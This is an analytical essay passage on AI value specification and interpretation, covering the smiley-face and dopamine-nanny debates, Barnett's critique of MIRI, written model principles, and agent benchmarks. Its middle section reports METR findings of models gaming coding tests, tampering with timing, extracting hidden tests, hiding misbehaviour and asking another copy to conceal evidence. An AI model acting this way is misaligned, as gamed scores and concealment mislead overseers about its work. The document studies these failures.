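Hibbard objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that this machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley from a human face. He pointed out that even simple neural networks could learn the difference. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, quotes him as adding that once people can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a good recogniser of human expressions.

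The objection isn't decisive, because Hibbard's design has two parts. The recogniser gives the score, and the rest of the machine learns about the world and looks for ways to raise the score. The planning part may contain the information that a molecular smiley isn't a person, but that won't stop it from making one if the recogniser gives the smiley the top score. Similarly, a student who finds out that the marking software rewards any essay containing "moreover" forty times can exploit this and still know what a good essay is.

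Hibbard therefore needs a recogniser as discerning as the planner. Hibbard (2006), in *Two draft papers*, an email to several discussion lists, complained that Yudkowsky had only described failures of particular primitive networks, not a general problem. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, quotes Yudkowsky's more general argument from 2011 that even a million training examples wouldn't include molecular smileys, so there is no guarantee that the network would learn to exclude every one that a superintelligence could design. If it did exclude them all, the machine would fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as it could make. Better recognition doesn't help with that, because the network would still be detecting only smiles.

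Testing might not reveal the flaw either. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky describes a machine that at first makes existing people smile, because pleasing them is the easiest way for a weak machine to get smiles. The method appears to work until the machine becomes able to manufacture smiles and changes its behaviour.

### Loosemore's nanny

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, sided with Hibbard and gave a more careful argument. His "nanny" is a machine whose programmers told it to maximise human pleasure, and which decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. The argument runs roughly as follows:

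1. A superintelligent machine knows that its reasoning is fallible. Its abstract concepts may not match anything in the world, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut searches short, so its conclusions may depend on where it stopped.
2. It has massive evidence that the drip conflicts with what its programmers intended, since it understands people and the programmers are telling it so.
3. If it goes ahead anyway, it is treating its own conclusion as beyond question, which contradicts what it knows about itself.
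4. No coherent intelligent system could tolerate that contradiction, so a machine like the nanny would break down or redesign itself before it did any harm.

In the third step, Loosemore attacks an assumption he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks people make it because they picture only one kind of AI, which has symbols with clear meanings, rules for combining them, and an explicit goal whose value it maximises.

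He contrasts this with "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements adjust to each other until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The system can override a weak constraint if enough others conflict with it. The system's motives would work the same way. Its idea of making people happy would be linked to thousands of others, such as that people usually want to choose how they live, and that they scream when someone forces a needle into them. The drip would violate nearly all of these, and one badly written line couldn't outweigh them. In effect, Loosemore applies holism to motives as well as beliefs. He adds that nobody has yet built a general intelligence of the logical kind, whereas about seven billion people are general intelligences of the swarm kind.

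The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a shorter version of the argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He held that intelligence includes interpreting a speaker's intentions in context and choosing actions that balance conflicting goals, so engineers couldn't build a superintelligence and forget to include these abilities. He also thought it odd to imagine engineers clever enough to build such a machine but willing to give it control of the world without testing it.

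Pinker is right that interpreting intentions takes intelligence, but con artists know exactly what their victims want and use that knowledge to rob them. One could define intelligence so that con artists don't have it, but they would be just as dangerous, and so would a machine with the same abilities. His point about testing is stronger, but it assumes that tests would expose the problem, and Yudkowsky's smile-making machine would pass them while it was weak.

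### A rescue by explosion

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a wish that goes wrong involves a device with no intelligence. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he imagines an "Outcome Pump", which contains a small time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome happens. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in because you use a wheelchair. The device doesn't understand English, so you give it a photograph of her and set it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

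The device also has a Regret Button. It resets almost every future in which you press the button, which is supposed to rule out results that would horrify you. But a burning beam falls on you before you can reach the button, and that outcome satisfies the device's setting because you never pressed it.

You could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. You also care whether she is burned or traumatised, and whether the family dog survives, and you can't predict which of these will matter until you know how the device will get her out. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." This is the qualification problem applied to wishes. He makes a large exception for genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. A lift that can only go up and down, for example, will not blow up the building, however badly you phrase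 the request.

Loosemore's remedy is "checking code", which compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky also thought this an extremely good idea, but warned that a programmer can write code for "do what I mean" and get that code wrong too. For example, if the code directs the machine to maximise its programmers' satisfaction, the best way to do so may be to rewire their brains. The DWIM program that nearly deleted a colleague's whole disk is a smaller example.

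Loosemore finds it baffling that a machine required to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before asking them.

The answer depends on how the programmers wrote the check. If the machine is built to maximise approval, rewiring the programmers is a good way to get more of it, but if it needs approval before every action, it can't start rewiring anyone without permission. Loosemore's version is therefore safer than the one Yudkowsky criticised. However, somebody still has to define what counts as asking. A machine could ask, "Shall I make everyone happy for the rest of their lives?", and take a yes as permission to put everyone on dopamine drips. To ask properly, it has to mention whatever the programmers would object to, just as the assistant booking the flight to Sydney had to mention that the meeting had moved. The machine may well know what they would object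 to, but the code has to make it tell them.

### Knowing what was meant, and caring

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, answered an earlier statement of Loosemore's view in 2013 with the slogan that the genie knows what you meant but doesn't care. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that the slogan is easy to misread as describing a disobedient machine. Bensinger's machine fully pursues the goal in its code. It also knows what the programmers had in mind when they wrote that goal, but this knowledge doesn't affect what it does.

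People are in a similar position with respect to evolution. MIRI's 2017 research agenda notes, in a passage Barnett quotes, that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't then find contraceptives abhorrent. Natural selection doesn't literally intend anything, but the example shows that an intelligent creature can understand the process that shaped it without adopting that process's "aims".

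Yudkowsky's more general claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence can serve almost any goal. In a reply to Yudkowsky's case for worrying about AI, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the thesis too full of jargon to be sure whether he agreed with it.

An obvious response to Bensinger is that if the machine will be able to work out what we meant, we should program it to do what we meant. His answer concerns the order of events:

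1. The programmers have to write the machine's first goal before any machine exists that can understand an instruction like "do what we mean".
2. At that stage the phrase is only a string of letters, so they must define in code what counts as a meaning, and they may get the definition slightly wrong.
3. The machine becomes more intelligent and can see the mistake.
4. It judges every action by the mistaken goal, including the action of correcting the goal, so it leaves the mistake alone.

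Assistance games are an attempt to provide the definition in the second step, but a programmer still has to supply the wishes people might have and a model of how people act on them.

### Whether the plan is a mistake by the machine's own standards

Suppose a library robot has to dry a soaked book and plans to put it in a very hot oven. If its goal is a dry book that someone can read, the plan fails by the robot's own standard, and it will stop when the librarian points out that paper burns. But suppose the goal in its code is to get the object's water content below 8%. If the librarian then says that nobody wants ash, the robot can believe this and still turn on the oven, because ash meets its goal.

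Loosemore's argument works for the readable book but not for the water content. Between the second and third steps, he moves from "my programmers didn't intend this" to "my reasoning has gone wrong". The robot can accept the first statement and deny the second without contradicting itself.

Admitting that it might be wrong could still change what a machine does. Suppose the nanny scores its options like this:

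| Plan | Score under the written goal | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| Put everyone on a drip | 10 | −100 |
| Help people live as they choose | 6 | 8 |

A machine that maximises the written score chooses the drip, even if it has the exact values in the last column. Let *p* be the probability that the drips fail and score 0. The expected score of the drip plan is 10(1 − *p*), which is below 6 when *p* is above 0.4. A warning from programmers that the tubes will leak therefore gives the nanny a reason to stop, but their objection that nobody wants a drip does so only if their anger makes the plan more likely to fail. In that case the nanny also has a reason to keep the plan secret.

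Loosemore could reply that the machine should doubt its goal as well as its forecasts. But Petersen (2020) points out in *Machines learning values* that judging one final value against another seems to require a further standard. The water-content robot has nothing else to judge its goal by. Loosemore's swarm design has thousands of constraints to judge a motive by, none of them final. It could find that one motive conflicts with the rest, as people do when they notice that their ambition is making their family miserable.

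But in that design, safety depends on which constraints the system has, and constraints can be coherent and still be wrong, just as a gang of burglars can have coherent motives. Loosemore also claims that even a badly designed logical AI would turn itself into a swarm system once it noticed the contradiction. This is his weakest point, because the machine would evaluate that change by its written goal too.

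Bensinger's argument also depends on the machine having a goal that is separate from its knowledge and fixed before it understands much. This was a natural assumption in 2013, but developers don't build language models that way.

### Language first, behaviour afterwards

A language model can already interpret a sentence like "do what the user means" before developers start training it to be an assistant. So the first two steps of Bensinger's argument are no longer true as stated for these systems.

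People at MIRI hadn't expected this. Barnett quotes a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky approved of someone else's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If that had been right, a machine that could follow English instructions would have arrived too late to help. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't predict that AI would reach GPT-4's level with language before it could match people at science in general.

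Barnett, an AI researcher, started a long debate in 2023 by arguing that MIRI should conclude from this that making AI safe was easier than it had thought. He separated three things that people tend to confuse:

- *Understanding* human values, which a machine may do silently or lie about.
- *Specifying* them, which means having a function people can use to find out how good or bad any outcome is.
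- *Caring* about them, which means acting to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly.

He argued that GPT-4 had made a lot of progress towards the second, though he didn't claim that it cares. If you describe an outcome and ask whether it is good, GPT-4 usually answers about as sensibly as an ordinary person, and it generally does what you intended rather than what you literally asked.

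MIRI's defenders replied that getting an AI to care had always been the hard part. Barnett answers with a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI. The first difficulty he named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about, which is a failure of specification. Barnett seems right that MIRI expected both specification and caring to be hard.

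In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his essay about the Outcome Pump, complaining that people were citing it as a prediction that superintelligent machines would fail to understand human values. He says the essay was about how much information human values contain, which affects what it takes to make a machine *want* the right things. That is a fair reading, since the essay is about a device with no mind. But he is answering a cruder criticism than Barnett's, one that Barnett had asked readers at the top of his post not to attribute to him.

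A better reply to Barnett is that a judge can be reliable on ordinary outcomes while its scores are still unsafe to maximise. Suppose a model scores plans from 0 to 100 and never gives a good plan more than 95, but for one plan in 10,000 it mistakenly gives a terrible plan 100. A machine that considers 20 plans has about a 0.2% chance of finding such a plan. A machine that considers a million will find about 100 of them and choose one. This is the smiley-face problem with a language model instead of a smile detector. Human judges have the same weakness, so Barnett's standard of judging about as well as a person is reasonable for filling a cauldron but may be too low for a machine that considers far more plans than people do.

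Barnett's argument also supports only part of the case against the specification claim. People can read GPT-4's verdicts but not a rule that produces them. Barnett accepts this, and thinks the complexity of human values shows only that machines have to learn them because nobody can write them out by hand. The values would then be specified by a training procedure rather than a definition.

Part of Bensinger's argument about the order of events also still holds. Developers have to decide what to reward in later training, and they often reward things that a program can check or a rater can judge quickly. In the spare key example, a rater who scores the reply immediately may well prefer "Done, it's in the kitchen drawer" to an objection, because the asker won't be locked out until weeks later. A model trained this way could understand why the drawer is a bad place for the key and still learn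 to put it there.

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned such a reward. The reward doesn't become a goal in the model's code, whereas it would in Bensinger's machine. "Do what the user meant", "please the user" and "pass the test" lead to the same behaviour most of the time, so the rewards alone can't determine which the model will follow when they conflict.

### Models that cheat and disown it

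Programming tasks with automatic scoring are a good place to look for such conflicts, because a model can sometimes score highly without doing the work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described many such cases in June 2025. In one, it asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a calculation. o3 instead returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, and interfered with the timing so that its own program seemed fast. It cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, where it could see the scoring code, and in fewer than 1% at a larger set of software tasks. When METR asked it ten times whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

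So o3 could tell that its shortcut wasn't what the user wanted. It is less certain that o3 took this into account while working, because a direct question can prompt a new thought, as when Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how the car would get washed if its owner walked.

A year later, cheating was common enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026) reported on 26 June that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

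METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

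| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. It also warns that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating in its documentation for the model.

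METR noted that the model sometimes hid its misbehaviour, and the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. A system that hides what it did must in some way represent that someone would object, so this concealment is better evidence of knowing without caring than o3's answers to a direct question. It is also more informative than the rate of cheating, because METR's definition of cheating doesn't require the model to recognise that it is cheating.

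These results count against Loosemore and Pinker. Language models are closer to a swarm relaxation system than to Loosemore's logical AI, since they have no explicit goal and weigh many learned associations at once. They interpret requests well, as both men expected of an intelligent system, but sometimes act against their own interpretation. Loosemore could fairly answer that cheating on a coding test is far less extreme than drugging the human race, and that the models take context into account in most conversations.

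The results don't fit Bensinger's machine well either. A machine with a single fixed goal would cheat whenever cheating raised its score, but o3 cheated often on one set of tasks and rarely on another. A more plausible explanation is that training left the models with several tendencies, including helping the user and raising the score, and that the situation affects which one they act on.

There is less evidence about foolish requests. In METR's tests, the request was sensible and the model's response defeated its purpose. The nearest examples of a model recognising a flaw in a request and going ahead anyway are the reasoning models that noted missing information but still answered, and Sonnet 4.5, which in roughly one in ten of its wrong answers acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. Confusion could explain these cases at least as well as indifference.

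METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If later models showed far less cheating, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders can't rule this out by testing a model before its release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

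## Written principles and tests of reasonable interpretation

Lawyers also deal with instructions that were written without foreseeing every case, and they manage without formally defining a sensible reading. They write in ordinary language and rely on judges and juries to apply it sensibly. AI developers now instruct their models in a similar way, and some researchers want to test for sensible interpretation instead of defining it.

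### Hay, surgeons and the reasonable person

A speed limit of 75 miles per hour is a rule that anyone with a speedometer can check, while a law against driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent" is a standard that takes judgement about the weather, the traffic and the brakes to apply. From the end of 1995, Montana applied only the standard to cars in daylight. In 1998 the state's supreme court overturned the conviction of a man who had driven at 85, because drivers couldn't tell from the law what speed it allowed. The legislature then brought back a numerical speed limit.

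A rule is easier to program, but it fails in cases its author didn't think of. For example, driving at 75 is too fast on ice but may be too slow for an ambulance. A standard covers both cases, provided that whoever applies it already has good judgement.

The best-known legal standard is the care that a "reasonable person" would take. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him that it might catch fire, he said he would chance it, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had followed his own best judgement, and that poor judgement was a misfortune rather than a fault. The court held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent man. The court didn't have to define prudence, because the jurors already knew enough about hay and fire to recognise carelessness.

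Courts can also depart from the literal words of a law when following them would be absurd. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone gave the example of a law in Bologna that punished anyone who drew blood in the streets. It didn't apply to a surgeon who bled a man who had collapsed there in a fit. The US Supreme Court cited this example in the 1860s, when it ruled that a law against obstructing the mail didn't protect a mail carrier from arrest for murder.

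Judges use this power sparingly, because a court that corrected every law it disliked would be making the laws itself. In 1978 the Supreme Court halted a nearly finished dam to save a small fish, because Congress had made no exception for dams in the Endangered Species Act. The doctrine applies to readings the lawmakers would have rejected, not to unwise policies they intended. It would help Amelia Bedelia with the towels, but not the person who wants the spare key in the kitchen drawer and means it. The key example is closer to a professional's duty to warn. English courts have held that a builder who can see that a client's instructions are dangerous may have to warn the client, even if someone else drew up the plans.

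### Contracts with gaps

Suppose you hire a decorator to paint your hall. The contract doesn't forbid painting over the light switches, but the decorator won't do it, and a court would side with you if he did. Economists call such a contract incomplete because it doesn't specify what to do in every situation.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the objective an engineer gives a machine to the written part of a contract. The objective differs from what people value, just as the contract about the hall omits the light switches. They suggest that contracts between people may necessarily be incomplete, in which case better drafting would never close the gap. Shared norms and institutions outside the contract fill it. They therefore propose research on machines that could replicate how people connect a contract with these norms and institutions.

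This shifts the work from the instruction's writer to its reader. Alice forgot to mention lava in her robot's objective, but she wouldn't have needed to mention it if the robot had known that nobody expects a worker to walk through lava. The proposal doesn't include a way to give a machine that knowledge. When it appeared in 2018, machines could make little use of unwritten norms, but language models have since learned many of them from text.

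Norms also fill only some of the gaps. A decorator can learn from the trade that clients want clean light switches, but not that this client's elderly father walks through the hall at night and will trip over the ladder. Many requests are foolish because of facts like this one, which are specific to the client's situation.

### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI published the current version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The Model Spec now has five core values, with "faithfulness to human intent" as the foundation.

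Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (2026) explains that faithfulness in this sense doesn't mean literal obedience. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model helping someone compare job offers may use a preference they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes this assumption visible and lets them correct it. OpenAI also added a section called "Consider context carefully". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an earlier update, in August, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

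The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old one and judged them similar in both philosophy and practice, so older versions are still a fair guide to the approach. The table shows how OpenAI (2025) wanted models to treat doubtful requests in the October 2025 version.

| Situation | What the model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An ambiguity where a guess will do | Guess, and state the assumption | Popular colleges in Rochester |
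| An ambiguity where a guess won't do | Ask, or cover every reading | Who is on the roster of "the giants" |
| The user may have made a slip | Ask before doing anything costly | A missing "not" |
| The user believes something false | Correct it gently, and don't keep arguing | The Earth is flat |
| The request conflicts with the user's own long-term goals | Point this out briefly, then respect the user's decision | A conscientious employee who doesn't agree to everything |

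The instruction in the last row covers the spare key. A model that followed it would object to the kitchen drawer, but would put the key there if the asker still insisted. However, OpenAI gave this instruction the lowest of its five levels of authority, so hints in the conversation can override it.

OpenAI provided no formula for telling the first row from the second. A model violates the guidance if it asks which Rochester the user means, or if it picks a team called the Giants without any clue. The model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, as in the Sydney flight example but without numbers. To estimate these, it should generally assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being". This is very close to the legal standard, and OpenAI, like the courts, does not define it.

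Other examples depend on who might be listening. If a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the model should hedge, because the user may be a child or a parent with a child nearby. OpenAI also limits what a model may do with the intentions it infers. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest how to approach the colleague, but it must not message the colleague without being asked.

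Anthropic calls the equivalent document for its Claude models a constitution. In the January 2026 version, it kept a short list of absolute prohibitions and otherwise preferred judgement to rules. One of its reasons is that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, for example, even when this doesn't help the person, may learn more generally to protect itself at the user's expense.

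Anthropic asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too loosely, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. Claude should also consider the goal behind a request and the standards a user wouldn't think to mention. For example, someone who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention any other bugs it notices. It should also volunteer information the user would probably want, which would include the location of the kitchen drawer.

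### How a document gets into a model

A document has no effect on a model until developers use it, either by including it in the model's input or by training on it. Anthropic described one training method, constitutional AI, in 2022:

1. The model drafts a reply to a request.
2. Prompted with a written principle, the model criticises its draft and rewrites it. Developers then train it on the rewritten replies.
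3. A model compares pairs of replies and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a second model to score replies.
4. Further training rewards the first model for replies that score well.

In deliberative alignment, OpenAI trains a model on written reasoning that applies the relevant guidelines to a request. The developers then leave the guidelines out of the input, so the model has to recall them. Another model with access to the guidelines scores its replies.

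In both methods, a model has to judge whether a reply fits the written principle. Suppose the principle is "Point out when a request would defeat its own purpose." If the model doesn't connect the drawer with the locked door, its criticism won't mention the problem, and the scoring model may reward "Done, it's in the drawer." A principle that requires judgement therefore relies on an ability that it neither defines nor creates. The reasonable-person standard in law likewise depends on jurors who already have mature judgement.

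Written principles can still improve how a model uses an ability it has. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did far better on the car-wash question when Jo told it to state the task first. Written principles can also settle questions that insight cannot, such as how far to defer to a user who insists on a bad plan. Training on them may make a model more willing to point out a flaw it has noticed.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings to supplement it. For grey areas, OpenAI provides lists of considerations and worked examples "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". It doubts that explicit rules will ever capture everything that matters, citing skills such as tracking someone's intent over time. It also acknowledges that training can't cover every situation, and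 that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

Some written guidance becomes unnecessary as models improve. OpenAI once advised models to show their working on hard calculations before answering, but newer models learn to do this from training that rewards right answers.

The worked examples work like past court decisions, and lawyers learn most from cases that could have gone either way. Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples are too easy. In these, several considerations point to the same answer, so neither a model nor a human reader can learn what OpenAI wants when considerations conflict.

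### The Genie coefficient

One could also try to measure good interpretation rather than describe it. In July 2026 Schneier and Raghavan proposed a "Genie coefficient", a measure of the gap between what a user asked an AI agent to do and what the agent did. It has no exact formula yet, unlike the Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality that its name puns on.

They distinguish two kinds of failure. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas his wish, follows the literal wording of a request but delivers something the user didn't want. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might change your phone number. A "golem" genie delivers what the user wanted but does damage in the process. Asked for a concert ticket, it might rent servers to pose as millions of buyers in the online queue. An agent can fail in both ways at once. Neither kind includes ordinary mistakes, such as fetching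 the second quarter's figures instead of the third's, or cases where an outsider has tricked the agent.

A test designer would build each task around a tempting choice that satisfies the literal request but a reasonable person would reject. The agent would work in a sealed copy of a real system, with tools it could misuse, and some tasks would have no honest solution. Another design puts the same request in several contexts that call for different actions. For example, "Is there any water in the refrigerator?" could come from a thirsty person in one version and from the technician with the film in another. An agent that always gives the same reply would fail one of them. The wording of the question could stay the same, unlike in CORE-100's pairs.

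Schneier and Raghavan would weight each failure by the harm it would cause, and would also penalise an agent for stalling, refusing or asking too much. Suppose one agent buys the wrong coffee ten times in 100 tasks, with a harm of 1 each time, and another breaks into an airline's database once, with a harm of 500. The first agent fails more often, but its total harm is 10 and the second's is 500. If the designers had set the harm of the break-in at 5, the first agent would also have the higher total harm, so the ranking depends on weights that somebody has to choose.

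So far this is a proposal, and nobody has published results from it. It also doesn't catch foolish requests, because the standard is what a reasonable person would take the request to mean. A reasonable person would take the spare-key request to mean the kitchen drawer, so an agent that put the key there without comment would pass. The designers could fix this by asking instead what a reasonable person would have done if given the request.

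### A working test in a car

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, January 2026) tests a narrower skill in voice assistants that control a car's functions, such as navigation, charging and the windows. The assistant has 58 tools and must follow 19 policies. A language model plays the driver, following a persona and instructions that the assistant can't see (*TRACE*, 2026).

Some of the tasks are ordinary requests. In others, the designers remove a tool, a setting or a piece of information that the task requires, and the assistant should admit that it can't do what the driver asked. If the tool for the rear-window heater is missing, for instance, it shouldn't claim to have switched the heater on. The remaining tasks are ambiguous, and the assistant should ask the driver only if it can't settle the ambiguity from the information available to it.

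The main score, Pass^3, is demanding because it counts a task only if the assistant succeeds in all three separate attempts. An assistant with an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed in all three only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time, but at least once 1 − 0.2³ ≈ 99% of the time.

Kirmayr and colleagues found that even the leading reasoning models were consistently right on fewer than half of the ambiguous tasks, because they acted too soon. When something was missing, the models often made up information or broke a policy to satisfy the driver. By the arithmetic above, a model could score below 50% and still be right almost four times out of five in a single attempt. That isn't reliable enough for a car, and a driver can't tell beforehand which attempt will fail.

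CAR-bench doesn't test for foolish requests, since a request for a heater that the assistant can't operate may be sensible. Its domain is also closed, like CO-OP's database, so ordinary code can do much of the checking. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), an entry in a competition based on the test, the language model proposes actions and fixed code makes the decisive checks. Where a manufacturer can list the tools and policies, programmers can specify, in the strict sense, at least part of the required caution.

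### Whether a test can be the specification

A test can define good judgement about requests only if its judges agree on the right responses, and often they don't. If an AI asks which Rochester a user means, one person will find the question helpful and another will find it irritating.

Using language models as judges makes testing cheaper but doesn't settle what the right response is. *SpecEval* (2025) turned documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts and used models to score the replies of 16 models. It checked whether a company's document, its model's behaviour and its own model's verdict on that behaviour were consistent. Some inconsistencies seemed to come from the document's exact wording, so a bad score doesn't always mean the model is at fault.

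An appeal court generally won't overturn a jury's verdict just because it would have decided differently, but it may do so if no reasonable jury could have reached that verdict. Test designers could handle disagreement similarly, by failing only the responses that almost no evaluator would accept. The test would then set a minimum standard and leave the disputed cases open, including many of the interesting ones.

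The number of cases is another limit. Suppose a system passes *n* randomly chosen cases without a single failure. The highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

CAR-bench has 254 public tasks. A perfect score on that many random cases would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 1.2%, or 12,000 failures in a million requests. This estimate applies only to requests like those in the test. If holism is right, the next foolish request may depend on a fact that no test case involved, such as a broken window catch.

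Developers can also tailor a system to a published test. *Policy as Code* (2026), another competition entry, describes a system based partly on the way CAR-bench passes tool results back to the assistant. This is legitimate engineering and may produce a better car assistant, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of good judgement elsewhere. OpenAI's own tests have a related problem. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents scenarios for measuring how well models follow the Spec, and a developer could train on scenarios just like them. Keeping some cases secret helps until they leak. Placing old requests in new contexts, as Schneier and Raghavan suggest, may help for longer, because a model that repeated a memorised answer would then get the new case wrong.

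All these objections also apply to tests of people. A driving test lasts less than an hour, examiners differ in strictness, and instructors teach their pupils the local test routes. Nobody has formally defined good driving, yet the licence is useful. Medical schools and bar associations also certify judgement by sampling it. If a finite test with human examiners is good enough for a surgeon, it seems unfair to require a formal definition for a machine.

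That is a good reply to the claim that a system must have a formal definition before people can trust it. But an examiner who watches someone drive through a roundabout can also assume much that the test doesn't cover, such as that the person won't drive into a river to save time. People's abilities tend to occur in familiar combinations, while those of language models are less predictable, as GPT-5.4's uneven results on car-wash questions showed. Reaching the same conclusion about a machine therefore requires a wider test.

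Besides passing exams, new surgeons spend years working under supervision, and they can lose their licences later. A company could treat an AI agent similarly by requiring a person to approve its bookings and payments until it has a good record. That record would be better evidence than any published test because it would come from real requests, including foolish ones that no test designer had imagined. But developers replace their models every few months, and the company would have to re-establish much of its trust with each new model.
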